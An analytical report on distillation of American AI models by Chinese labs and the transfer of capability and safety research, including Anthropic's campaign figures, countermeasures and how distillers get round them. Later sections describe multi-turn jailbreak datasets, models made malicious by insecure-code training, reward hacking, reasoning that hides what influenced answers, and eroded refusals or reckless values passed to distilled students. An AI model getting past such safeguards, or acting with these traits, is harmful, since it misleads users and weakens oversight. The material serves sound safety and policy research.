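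People carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings made a training run fail. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work there. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists researchers who return from America among the US-derived sources of Chinese capability, alongside espionage, distillation and smuggled chips. It is hard to say how much of a returning engineer's skill counts as American, because many of these engineers learned their mathematics in China and then helped to build the American models.

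Espionage could matter more than everything else on this list. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal the weights of American models and that the companies can't currently prevent it. A group that stole the weights would have the model immediately, without having to train an imitation, but it still wouldn't know how to build the next one.

Chinese labs also depend on American chips. According to 80,000 Hours, these chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy or smuggle some of them but rent most of them abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand. But a company that rents a chip pays for it, and nobody else can use that chip at the same time. Access to chips therefore helps explain why the lag is short, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs can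 get American research cheaply.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation has become more useful as developers have changed how they train their best models. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to The Economist. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. This uses a lot of compute, and the companies also pay experts such as mathematicians to write worked solutions. The finished model's answers contain much of what this work produced. A rival that collects them can skip many of the failed attempts and keep its own chips for training, as an earlier Economist article in Mint explains. The rival gets the skill this way, but not the method that produced it. It can also target particular skills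 by choosing what to ask, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes.

Accusations go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published evidence of such campaigns. Anthropic's was the most detailed, according to Toner's (2026) US Senate testimony. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on "agentic coding", where a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself.

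Anthropic's next report, in September, described a much larger effort. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba had collected over 151 million of them within three months, targeting software engineering and "long-horizon" tasks, which take many steps to complete. The phone maker Xiaomi had collected its customers' coding sessions.

In both reports a single company accounts for about four-fifths of the traffic. The other two companies named in February, DeepSeek and Moonshot, together accounted for about three million exchanges, yet they made some of the best Chinese models. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a company gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the February campaigns "very mixed", judging by what the labs were using Claude for. It adds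 that nobody outside the labs knows how much they did undetected.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which decided which accounts belonged together, who was behind them and which requests were attempts at distillation. The company also has a commercial interest in the result and campaigns for government action. Its essay on what AI competition could look like in 2028 asks policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on chips. Some evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. The Economist reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This fits distillation, although a model could also learn to identify itself that way from the many chatbot transcripts on the open web.

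The US government has taken Anthropic's side. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese and other foreign actors of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he also mentioned "jailbreaking" (wording requests to get round a model's restrictions) in his memo and claimed that the copiers strip out safety features. Kratsios called ordinary distillation legitimate. He promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them develop joint defences and look for ways to hold the culprits responsible.

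Three American security agencies followed with a joint warning in September, which ITPro covered in *What is AI distillation?*. They said that Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

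The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not replied publicly when The Economist wrote about the accusation that month. Tom's Hardware says that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. China's commerce ministry has given the fullest answer, denying the agencies' allegations and saying that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". In at least one reported case, the American startup Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model (South China Morning Post, cited in Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Unlike the alleged Chinese distillation, this did not require false accounts, because Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi's weights. Some Chinese researchers also find it hypocritical for companies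 to complain about distillation when they trained their own models on other people's writing.

### Cutting off the supply

American companies have tried to stop distillation mainly by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and they also use automated classifiers to detect extraction attempts and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. In August someone found a way to recover the hidden reasoning, and both companies have since moved to block it. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover the reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. Anthropic has also begun to charge for requests that its model recognises as distillation and refuses. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University, the two companies also share information about suspicious activity through the Frontier Model Forum. They set up the forum with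 Microsoft to advance safety research.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests the new measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. A company willing to risk that much revenue presumably believes distillation does it real harm. But a 90% reduction would leave 18 million of September's 180 million messages, more than the 16 million that alarmed Anthropic in February. Anthropic also can't count collection it fails to detect.

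Distillers have several ways round these defences:

- Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data.
- Foreign developers buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.
- Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models trained on those reconstructions improved dramatically, according to ChinaTalk.

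Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When a model solves a mathematics problem, the answer may be a single number, and nearly all the value lies in the steps that led to it. When it writes software, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so a rival that buys access can see every step and train on those that led to working code. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have gained the most from following American labs in coding, and have come closest to matching them there, which would fit the tasks that MiniMax and Alibaba chose.

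Anthropic expects attackers to find ways past its safeguards. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation. Still, the measures seem to be causing some trouble. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information has reported that DeepSeek is struggling with the hidden reasoning. If the gap widens over the next year, it will be hard to tell how much these measures contributed, because the stricter rules on renting chips arrived at about the same time.

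### What Chinese labs develop themselves

Several close observers of Chinese AI think Washington overestimates how much distillation helps Chinese labs. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that it helps them get started on reasoning but says they do serious engineering research of their own. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and describes Moonshot's "agent swarms", in which many copies of a model divide up a task, as homegrown. His objection is to the fraud that some labs use to get American models' outputs, and he expects that ending distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

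Technical writers have made similar points. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers outputs from leading models very useful for a "cold start", when a model has no reasoning ability to build on, but doesn't think Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without them. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, disputes that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, saying it would cost too much and wouldn't help much. He acknowledges that Anthropic has reported DeepSeek and others using its models in a similar way, but doubts that the effect was substantial.

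These views can be reconciled with IFP's estimate. In the formula above, losing distillation would push China from about 6.5 months behind to about 13, after which it would keep improving at the same rate as America. That is a big difference for someone concerned with the size of the American lead, but it would still leave China able to build good models without American help, a few months later.

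Chinese labs have also produced methods of their own. DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China that American researchers recognise such published work as genuine innovation. ChinaTalk says that Chinese advances spill over to American labs too, though American innovations far outnumber them. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, is more critical. According to AI Under Heaven, he thinks Chinese breakthroughs have made models more efficient without developing the underlying principles. A lab that is short of chips has good reason to work on efficiency, and its rivals' outputs don't help it do so.

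Distillation may not be free-riding in the strict sense, which requires the borrower to do less research than it otherwise would. A lab that trains on Claude's answers needs less compute for reinforcement learning, but chips are so scarce in China that the lab will probably use the saved compute for other experiments. Distillation may therefore change what Chinese labs research more than how much.

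ByteDance is the closest there is to a test of what happens when a Chinese lab gives up distillation. According to The Economist, when Zhang Yiming announced his ban on distilling other companies' models in July 2026, he acknowledged that going without distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This suggests that distillation considerably helps the companies that still use it. The test is imperfect because ByteDance had already banned distillation of closed models such as Claude in 2023, having distilled OpenAI's products before that. ByteDance can also afford to offer an inferior model while it learns to do without distillation, because it has other businesses. Some researchers at Chinese labs see another reason to learn. They suggest that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, the work may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that a lab used to distilling won't have.

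## Which safety research Chinese developers use and what they contribute

Some of the methods that made chatbots usable began as American safety research, and Chinese developers use them too. Their technical reports on how they trained their models often cite the work they built on, so borrowing is fairly easy to establish. To be free-riding, Chinese developers would also have to do less safety work of their own because they can borrow, and citations can't show whether they do.

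### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't easily define. In the version for language models, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a "reward model" to predict their choices. If r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, then:

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

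The function σ converts the difference in scores into a probability, so equal scores give 50%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. OpenAI used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to build ChatGPT.

DeepSeek took up the same approach. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) it describes using reward models to bring the model into line with human preferences. But it had already replaced an expensive part of the process. OpenAI's usual algorithm trains an extra model alongside the main one, just to estimate what score to expect. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the main model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other:

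advantage of answer i = (r_i − average r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dropping the extra model saves memory, which suits a lab short of chips. Zhipu used GRPO in training GLM-5, with 32 answers in each group, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). Many Western developers have also adopted GRPO.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, does away with the reward model. They showed that a language model already contains an implied score for each answer:

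r = β × log(π / π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, and β controls how far the model may drift from π_ref. The full formula has another term, which cancels out because it is the same for both answers. A developer can put this score into the formula for human preferences and train directly on a file of preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning.

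Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 in 2024 with DPO, an American method, and then with GRPO, a Chinese one. Its scoring criteria for the GRPO round included harmlessness, freedom from bias, truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness and relevance. *Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on writing principles for national AI models, credits Anthropic's Amanda Askell and her colleagues with the overlapping aims of "helpfulness, honesty, and harmlessness".

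By 2026 DeepSeek had published a substitute for conventional RLHF, an American method it had been using less than two years earlier. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it explains that conventional RLHF requires people to label many answers, and that it no longer uses reward models that give a single score. Instead, the model judges its own answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria, and training improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek says this works better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

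### Written principles and filters

DeepSeek's rubrics resemble Constitutional AI, an earlier American method that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) credits to Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. The method trains a model to criticise and revise its answers against a written set of principles. *Living constitutions* explains that this feedback can replace or supplement human labels.

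According to *DeepSeek V3*, an online primer on the model, DeepSeek used "the constitutional AI approach" for general questions whose answers are hard to verify. It used V3's own votes on the quality of answers as feedback. Anthropic developed the technique mainly to train a harmless assistant without thousands of human judgements about harmful text. DeepSeek used it for a somewhat different purpose, to get feedback wherever a program couldn't check the answer.

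Written principles also let outsiders see what a developer is aiming for. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes this as an advantage of the method because people can audit the principles and argue for changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how their models should behave. DeepSeek's V4 report describes its rubric-based training but doesn't list the rubrics, so readers can't tell whether any of them concern safety.

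Filter models, which check requests and answers, spread in a similar way. Meta released an influential one, Llama Guard, in December 2023, with weights that anyone could download. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard followed in September 2025, in three sizes and covering 119 languages and dialects. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", so developers can be stricter or more lenient in borderline cases. One version checks an answer word by word as the main model writes it, so the service can cut the answer off partway through.

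Alibaba was a fast follower with Qwen3Guard, but it had to collect and label its own training examples, and it released the model for others to use. The model's list of harmful categories includes politically sensitive topics, reflecting reasons for filtering that Chinese companies have and Meta doesn't.

Moonshot also uses a filter on its own service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 there, with the filter active, and on another company's servers, without it.

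### What the latest reports leave out

The newest technical reports describe engineering in much more detail than safety. The table of contents of DeepSeek's V4 report lists sections on attention, memory, training stability, Chinese writing, search and office work, but none on safety. To build V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and then merged them, with specialities that included mathematics, coding, agents and following instructions.

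Zhipu calls the last part of GLM-5's training "human-style alignment". It names three aims for the general reinforcement learning at this stage: correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks such as writing and translation. Safety isn't among them, though correctness has some bearing on safety because, as Zhipu points out, a factual error can mislead the user even in a polished answer. Zhipu also discusses "reward hacking", in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. American safety researchers have worried about this for a decade, but Zhipu treats it as an ordinary obstacle to training a good model.

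*GLM-5* also shows that Zhipu draws on Anthropic's published material. In one footnote, Zhipu writes that interleaved thinking, in which a model reasons before each use of a tool, "was first introduced by" Anthropic, and links to Claude's documentation. In another, it credits Claude for the practice of keeping earlier reasoning across a conversation. Zhipu presents both as ways to improve performance on long tasks.

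For its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot tested the model's safety by running simulated attacks with Promptfoo, an American open-source tool. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists the subjects of Moonshot's 47-page report *Kimi K3* (2026) as architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation, and the evaluation could include safety tests.

Qwen is harder to trace through its reports because Alibaba announced versions 3.5 and 3.6 in blog posts in early 2026. The fullest public account of how Alibaba handles safety is still the one for Qwen3Guard.

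A developer may do safety work without reporting it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report of a rival open model, reports that Moonshot's K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for staying safe over long conversations. Models seldom score that high without deliberate safety work. American developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing what they tested for and what went wrong. If Moonshot does similar work without publishing the results, K3's users may be safer, but other developers can't learn from it.

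### Promises and practice

Chinese companies have also borrowed institutional practices, though mostly as promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading American developers promised to decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would be unacceptable and what they would do if a model came close to having them. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign. The commitments weren't purely American, since the British and South Korean governments organised them.

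That December, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the two documents make similar commitments, sometimes in identical language, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. Both include red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses) and openness about what models can and can't do. The Chinese version has more on data security and open-source releases.

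However, the Chinese companies didn't adopt the central part of the Seoul text, the red lines and the steps to take on reaching them. Singer suggests that Beijing may have thought red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show support for AI. A company that signed only the Chinese version promised to look for severe dangers but didn't commit to any particular action if it found one.

Disclosure since the pledge has been patchy. DeepSeek released V3 that same month, and *DeepSeek V3*, its entry in MIT's AI Agent Index, lists "None" for guardrails, monitoring and restrictions on customers. The entry records what is publicly known about a model whose weights anyone can download, so it may not describe DeepSeek's own chatbot. DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when it published a safety report on R1 that described the company's system for controlling risks, but R1 had been available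 since January.

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most substantial Chinese counterpart to the American companies' safety policies. It includes the red lines that the industry pledge lacked and adds "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory also published test results for Chinese and Western models on risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. It found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one.

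The laboratory has published work that can be examined, which is not the case for the pledge. It trains its own models, so it counts as a developer, although it isn't one of the commercial leaders. But its framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, and testing another developer's model after release can't delay that release.

China also has a counterpart, at least in name, to the government institutes that test AI in Britain and America. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. At the time, the association did not test models itself, but some of its members did, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They tested for risks ranging from content that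 harms China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found the quality of some of this work hard to judge.

The association's history shows how ideas can spread without anyone selling or stealing them. A small group of Chinese scientists began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then made the subject more respectable at home by taking part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signing an American non-profit's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After Britain and America founded their institutes, well-connected experts adapted the idea to fit Chinese politics, but so far their version has no laboratory like those in the British and American institutes.

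### What holds Chinese safety work back

Nearly everyone in Chinese AI must know about the American debate. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. He found that 85% were neutral in framing and estimated that two of the essays had each reached over a million readers. Chinese editors softened the politics. One financial outlet translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The warnings about losing control of AI remained intact. Duff thinks this makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced systems without knowing about the danger, though he doesn't claim that their systems will be safe.

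Chinese developers direct much of their safety effort toward getting official approval. A company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it can legally launch it. According to China Media Project, the standard that took effect in November 2025 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the company must update at least monthly. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and some of the others match international concerns. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge contributed to the standard.

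A Chinese developer therefore needs people who can red-team a model, filter its training data and control its answers. Those skills would also be useful for preventing a model from helping someone make a pathogen. But a company may launch its model once it passes the official tests, and extra tests for rarer and more serious dangers cost money and might delay the release.

Outside the companies and the state, there is very little money. ChinaTalk argues that the main bottleneck is material rather than ideological, and its figures show why an independent group would struggle:

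- Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in America.
- Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total. In America individuals gave 67%, and rich individuals have funded much of the Western work on AI safety.
- A 2016 law made foreign non-profits register or find an approved Chinese partner. Many Chinese groups that had got 80–90% of their money from abroad came to rely on domestic donors to the same extent.

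For comparison, ChinaTalk's author estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety.

Most Chinese AI safety research takes place in institutions that also do other work. The Beijing Academy also trains models for general use, and even Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a dedicated safety programme, develops its own family of models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes relies on people who already work elsewhere. ChinaTalk says that only a handful of full-time safety positions exist outside poorly funded doctoral programmes, and that for many people in China worrying about AI is "more of a hobby".

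This explains the lack of a Chinese METR better than it explains the companies' behavior. Alibaba and ByteDance can hire a safety team without donations. The startups have less money to spare, but the view among Moonshot's staff that safety research is overrated suggests that ideology also plays some part.

### What other countries get from China

Chinese safety research is growing despite these limits. Monthly paper output grew about 25-fold between 2023 and mid-2026, according to counts that Nathan Labenz reported. ChinaTalk reports that about one in ten papers in Concordia's database of Chinese frontier AI safety research comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. These counts depend on what the compiler regards as safety. They also give the same weight to a small variation on a known attack as to a new training method, and they leave out work that companies don't publish.

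Use of the work by other researchers is stronger evidence. In 2024 Qibing Ren and colleagues, several of them at Shanghai AI Laboratory, released the SafeMTData dataset with a study of attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several conversational turns. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still answer it when the question is split into harmless-looking parts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a study of classifiers that look for signs of danger in a model's internal activity, cites the dataset and Qwen models from version 1.5 to 3.6.

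Chinese model weights have probably helped safety research more than Chinese datasets have. Many experiments require retraining a model or looking inside it, which outsiders can't do with Claude or the main GPT models. Qwen is convenient because it comes in many sizes, some small enough to run on a single chip. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for instance, tests whether safety training works better if it starts before the usual fine-tuning stage. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, adding an earlier stage of safety training on examples the model had generated itself reduced the average success rate of attacks from 30.3% to 12.5%. The researchers repeated the experiment on larger Qwen3 models to see whether the result held.

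Western groups have used the weights of Chinese models for some well-known results. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The team found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and, less often, in a Qwen coding model. Because anyone could download Qwen, other researchers could investigate what had changed inside it.

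American companies also benefit from Chinese models. Researchers in an Anthropic programme used a small Qwen model and one of Meta's to find internal patterns corresponding to traits such as flattery. Anthropic also tested whether the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and Claude included what influenced their answers. When a hint affected the answer, it appeared in R1's reasoning 39% of the time and in Claude's 25%. DeepSeek made this comparison possible by showing R1's full reasoning, whereas American developers have increasingly hidden their own models' reasoning to prevent distillation.

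Alibaba and DeepSeek released their weights mainly to win customers, recruits and recognition, and the safety research is a by-product. Training these models was expensive, and the researchers who experiment on them pay none of that cost. Under the definition used for Chinese labs, this would count as American free-riding if American companies would otherwise have released more models for researchers to study. Nobody knows whether they would have, and findings from small Qwen models may not apply to the largest American models.

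### Whether borrowing replaces Chinese work

American research has most plausibly displaced Chinese effort on basic training methods. A company that sells a chatbot needs a way to make it follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Without RLHF and DPO, Chinese developers would have had to look for a method themselves. Reading the published research saved them that work, which is free-riding on a discovery, as the theory of best-shot goods predicts.

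But Chinese developers continued to do research in the same area. DeepSeek published GRPO and then an alternative to conventional reward models, and Alibaba released a set of filter models. All of this work built on American research and added to the public literature. Cohen and Levinthal would expect this of companies that learn from their rivals by doing their own research. This research also makes products better, so the companies had commercial reasons to do it whether or not it made anyone safer.

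The leading Chinese companies have published little on dangerous-capability testing or on plans for stopping a risky release. Most of this shortfall looks like neglect rather than free-riding, because the companies would have no obvious new reason to do more if American developers stopped publishing their own tests and policies. The Chinese government would still approve models largely on political grounds, donors would still face the same laws, and chips would still be scarce. The researchers in Shanghai and Beijing who do work on these problems would have less to build on.

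The rapid growth in Chinese safety papers also suggests that borrowing American work encourages Chinese research, at least in universities and state laboratories. This isn't conclusive, because Chinese models became much more capable over the same years and would have attracted more attention from safety researchers anyway. If a Chinese company cut or cancelled a safety project because an American one had already published the answer, that would be better evidence that borrowing replaces research. No company has described doing this, but a company that had done it would have little reason to say so.

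## Whether a copied model inherits the original's safety

The second premise of the free-riding argument is that safety work reaches Chinese developers as easily as capabilities do. Published methods such as RLHF did reach them, but a developer that distills Claude by training on its answers gets only what those answers contain. If Claude's caution transferred along with its programming skill, the developer would get the benefits of safety training without doing any. Experiments on smaller models suggest that skill transfers much more reliably than the tendency to refuse, although some other tendencies can transfer unintentionally.

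### What a student learns from a teacher's answers

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. In the simplest form of distillation, the developer takes its file of the teacher's answers and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log q(next word | question, answer so far)

Here q is the probability the student gives to the word the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over every word of the answer. The loss is low when the student would have written much the same thing. The formula has no term for safety, so the most direct way for a student to learn to refuse is to train on refusals in the file.

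The file will probably contain few refusals. The copier writes the questions, and *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese campaigns the company discovered concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Claude would seldom have a reason to refuse such requests. The copier also decides which answers to keep. A refusal to repair a program doesn't help teach a model to repair programs, so a sensible copier discards it along with the wrong answers. Anthropic adds that some distillers want Claude to generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A model trained on those tasks works out its own answers and may never imitate Claude's.

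Much of a commercial model's protection comes from filters on the company's servers and staff who close abusive accounts. Copying the model's answers doesn't reproduce these, so a copier that wants such protections has to build them, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard.

The student model has usually had some safety training before distillation starts, and further training can erode its effects. A distilled model may therefore be unsafe because distillation did not transfer the teacher's safe behavior, because further training eroded the student's own, or because the developer deliberately stripped it out.

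### Refusals after distillation

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models that it had made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on 800,000 examples. The smaller models are a convenient test case for researchers. The original Qwen and Llama models are also public, so anyone can compare the models before and after this training.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, did this at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. Their Chinese benchmark had multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should decline. For the latter, they recorded how often each model refused, responded responsibly and said something harmful. They published averages with and without R1, so readers can calculate R1's own results.

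| | Recognised risky content | Refused | Responded responsibly | Gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six original models | 76.2% | 60.7% | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| The same six after distillation | 74.0% | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (calculated) | 71.4% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 0.7% |
| The six distilled models after extra safety training | 83.1% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.6% |

R1 refused more often than the original models did. If its students had inherited its refusals, their refusal rate should have risen towards R1's 68%, but it fell slightly. Their rate of harmful answers did fall towards R1's, so distillation seems to have reduced harmful answers without increasing refusals. It also made the models' responses less responsible.

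Results varied considerably around the averages. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost almost ten points at recognising risky content, while the smaller Llama model gained seven, perhaps because the training examples improved its Chinese. Two Qwen models that had given no harmful answers before distillation gave a few afterwards. All six models got worse at recognising discrimination. The benchmark reflects official Chinese concerns, with categories such as inciting separatism, so the results may not hold for requests about weapons.

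A student can lose its caution even if the teacher is well behaved and the training material is harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from larger members of the same families, using a standard set of ordinary instructions. All the teachers and students had already had safety training. The researchers tried two formats, one with the usual markers for the user's and the assistant's turns and one in plain text. Afterwards they measured how often the students complied with harmful requests. These were the largest increases for each student:

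| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, chat format | After, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 18% |

The chat format also produced the bigger gains in usefulness, so a developer that chose a format for performance alone would pick the one that did more damage to safety. Budathoki and colleagues think the student's format is the main cause, but their results complicate this, because the damage was small when only the student or only the teacher used the chat format. The experiment also differs from what Chinese companies are accused of. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which a company can do if it has the teacher's weights, but a company that collects answers through a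 paid service generally has only the text.

Safety can also improve in one respect while it declines in another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models endorsed stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models, and were slightly more toxic. But in one test of attempts to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models.

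Comparing a distilled model with an American one reveals less about distillation. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, put 1,260 test questions to OpenAI's o3-mini and to the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, one of the distilled Llama models. The R1 version gave unsafe answers 12% of the time and o3-mini 1.2%. The difference could come from Meta's original training or from anything DeepSeek did afterwards. On the Chinese benchmark, the original Llama model of that size gave harmful answers twice as often as the distilled one.

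### Tendencies that pass through harmless answers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait and trained a student model on teacher outputs that had nothing to do with the trait, and the student acquired it anyway. The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the model before its developer gave it a particular character. When both start from the same weights, the small adjustments that make the student imitate the teacher on one subject also tend to move it towards the teacher on others, a connection that is missing when the starting weights differ.

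König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much lost safety passes on in this way. They weakened the refusals of two small models to varying degrees, had them answer harmless questions, and trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. They also trained control students on answers from the intact teachers. Their measure compares the rise in the student's rate of unsafe answers with the rise in the teacher's:

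transfer = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − intact teacher)

At the strongest setting, the weakened Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 4% when intact. Its student gave unsafe answers to 60%, compared with 6% for the control student. The transfer, which is the student's increase divided by the teacher's, was therefore (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. For Llama it was 0.32, and the student barely changed until its teacher was badly compromised. The researchers used only 100 test requests and one automated judge, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

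Subliminal learning is most relevant when a developer makes small models from its own large ones. If the large model has a safety problem, checking the small model's training text for harmful content may not keep the problem out. Anthropic and Moonshot each train their own base models, so Claude and Kimi presumably have different ones. Subliminal learning alone therefore shouldn't give Kimi much of Claude's character.

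More recent work suggests that the condition may be less strict. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a Qwen model to accept the risk of harming people when an operational goal conflicted with human welfare, and another version to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered ordinary science and technology questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three student models from different families, including IBM's Granite, on this data.

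The students got better at answering the questions and also picked up the teachers' attitudes. In a test where an AI agent must choose between achieving its objective and avoiding harm to people, Granite avoided harm 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the reckless one. A small Qwen student scored 59% and 31%. The cautious teacher's students were also more hesitant when only property was at risk, so they had become more cautious in general, not just better at protecting people.

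A reader would not notice most of the difference between the two teachers' texts. Tang and Yen looked for places where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up about 2% of the text and often fell on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding them from training reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23 percentage points to 10. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. Later training on preferred and rejected answers made the students more careful but left a difference between them.

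This is the best evidence that a copier could inherit some of a teacher's values without trying to, but it has important limits. The cautious and reckless teachers had no consistent effect on their students' scores on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests. A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had a weaker influence, and hardly any on Granite. The researchers had also deliberately pushed their teachers in opposite directions, so an ordinary teacher might influence its students less.

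Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model. In the same experiments, Tang and Yen found that a teacher could influence a student through scores alone. When Granite trained on its own answers, it avoided harm 43% of the time if the cautious teacher had scored them and 33% if the reckless one had. However, the teachers scored each word, which gave Granite much more information than an overall grade would.

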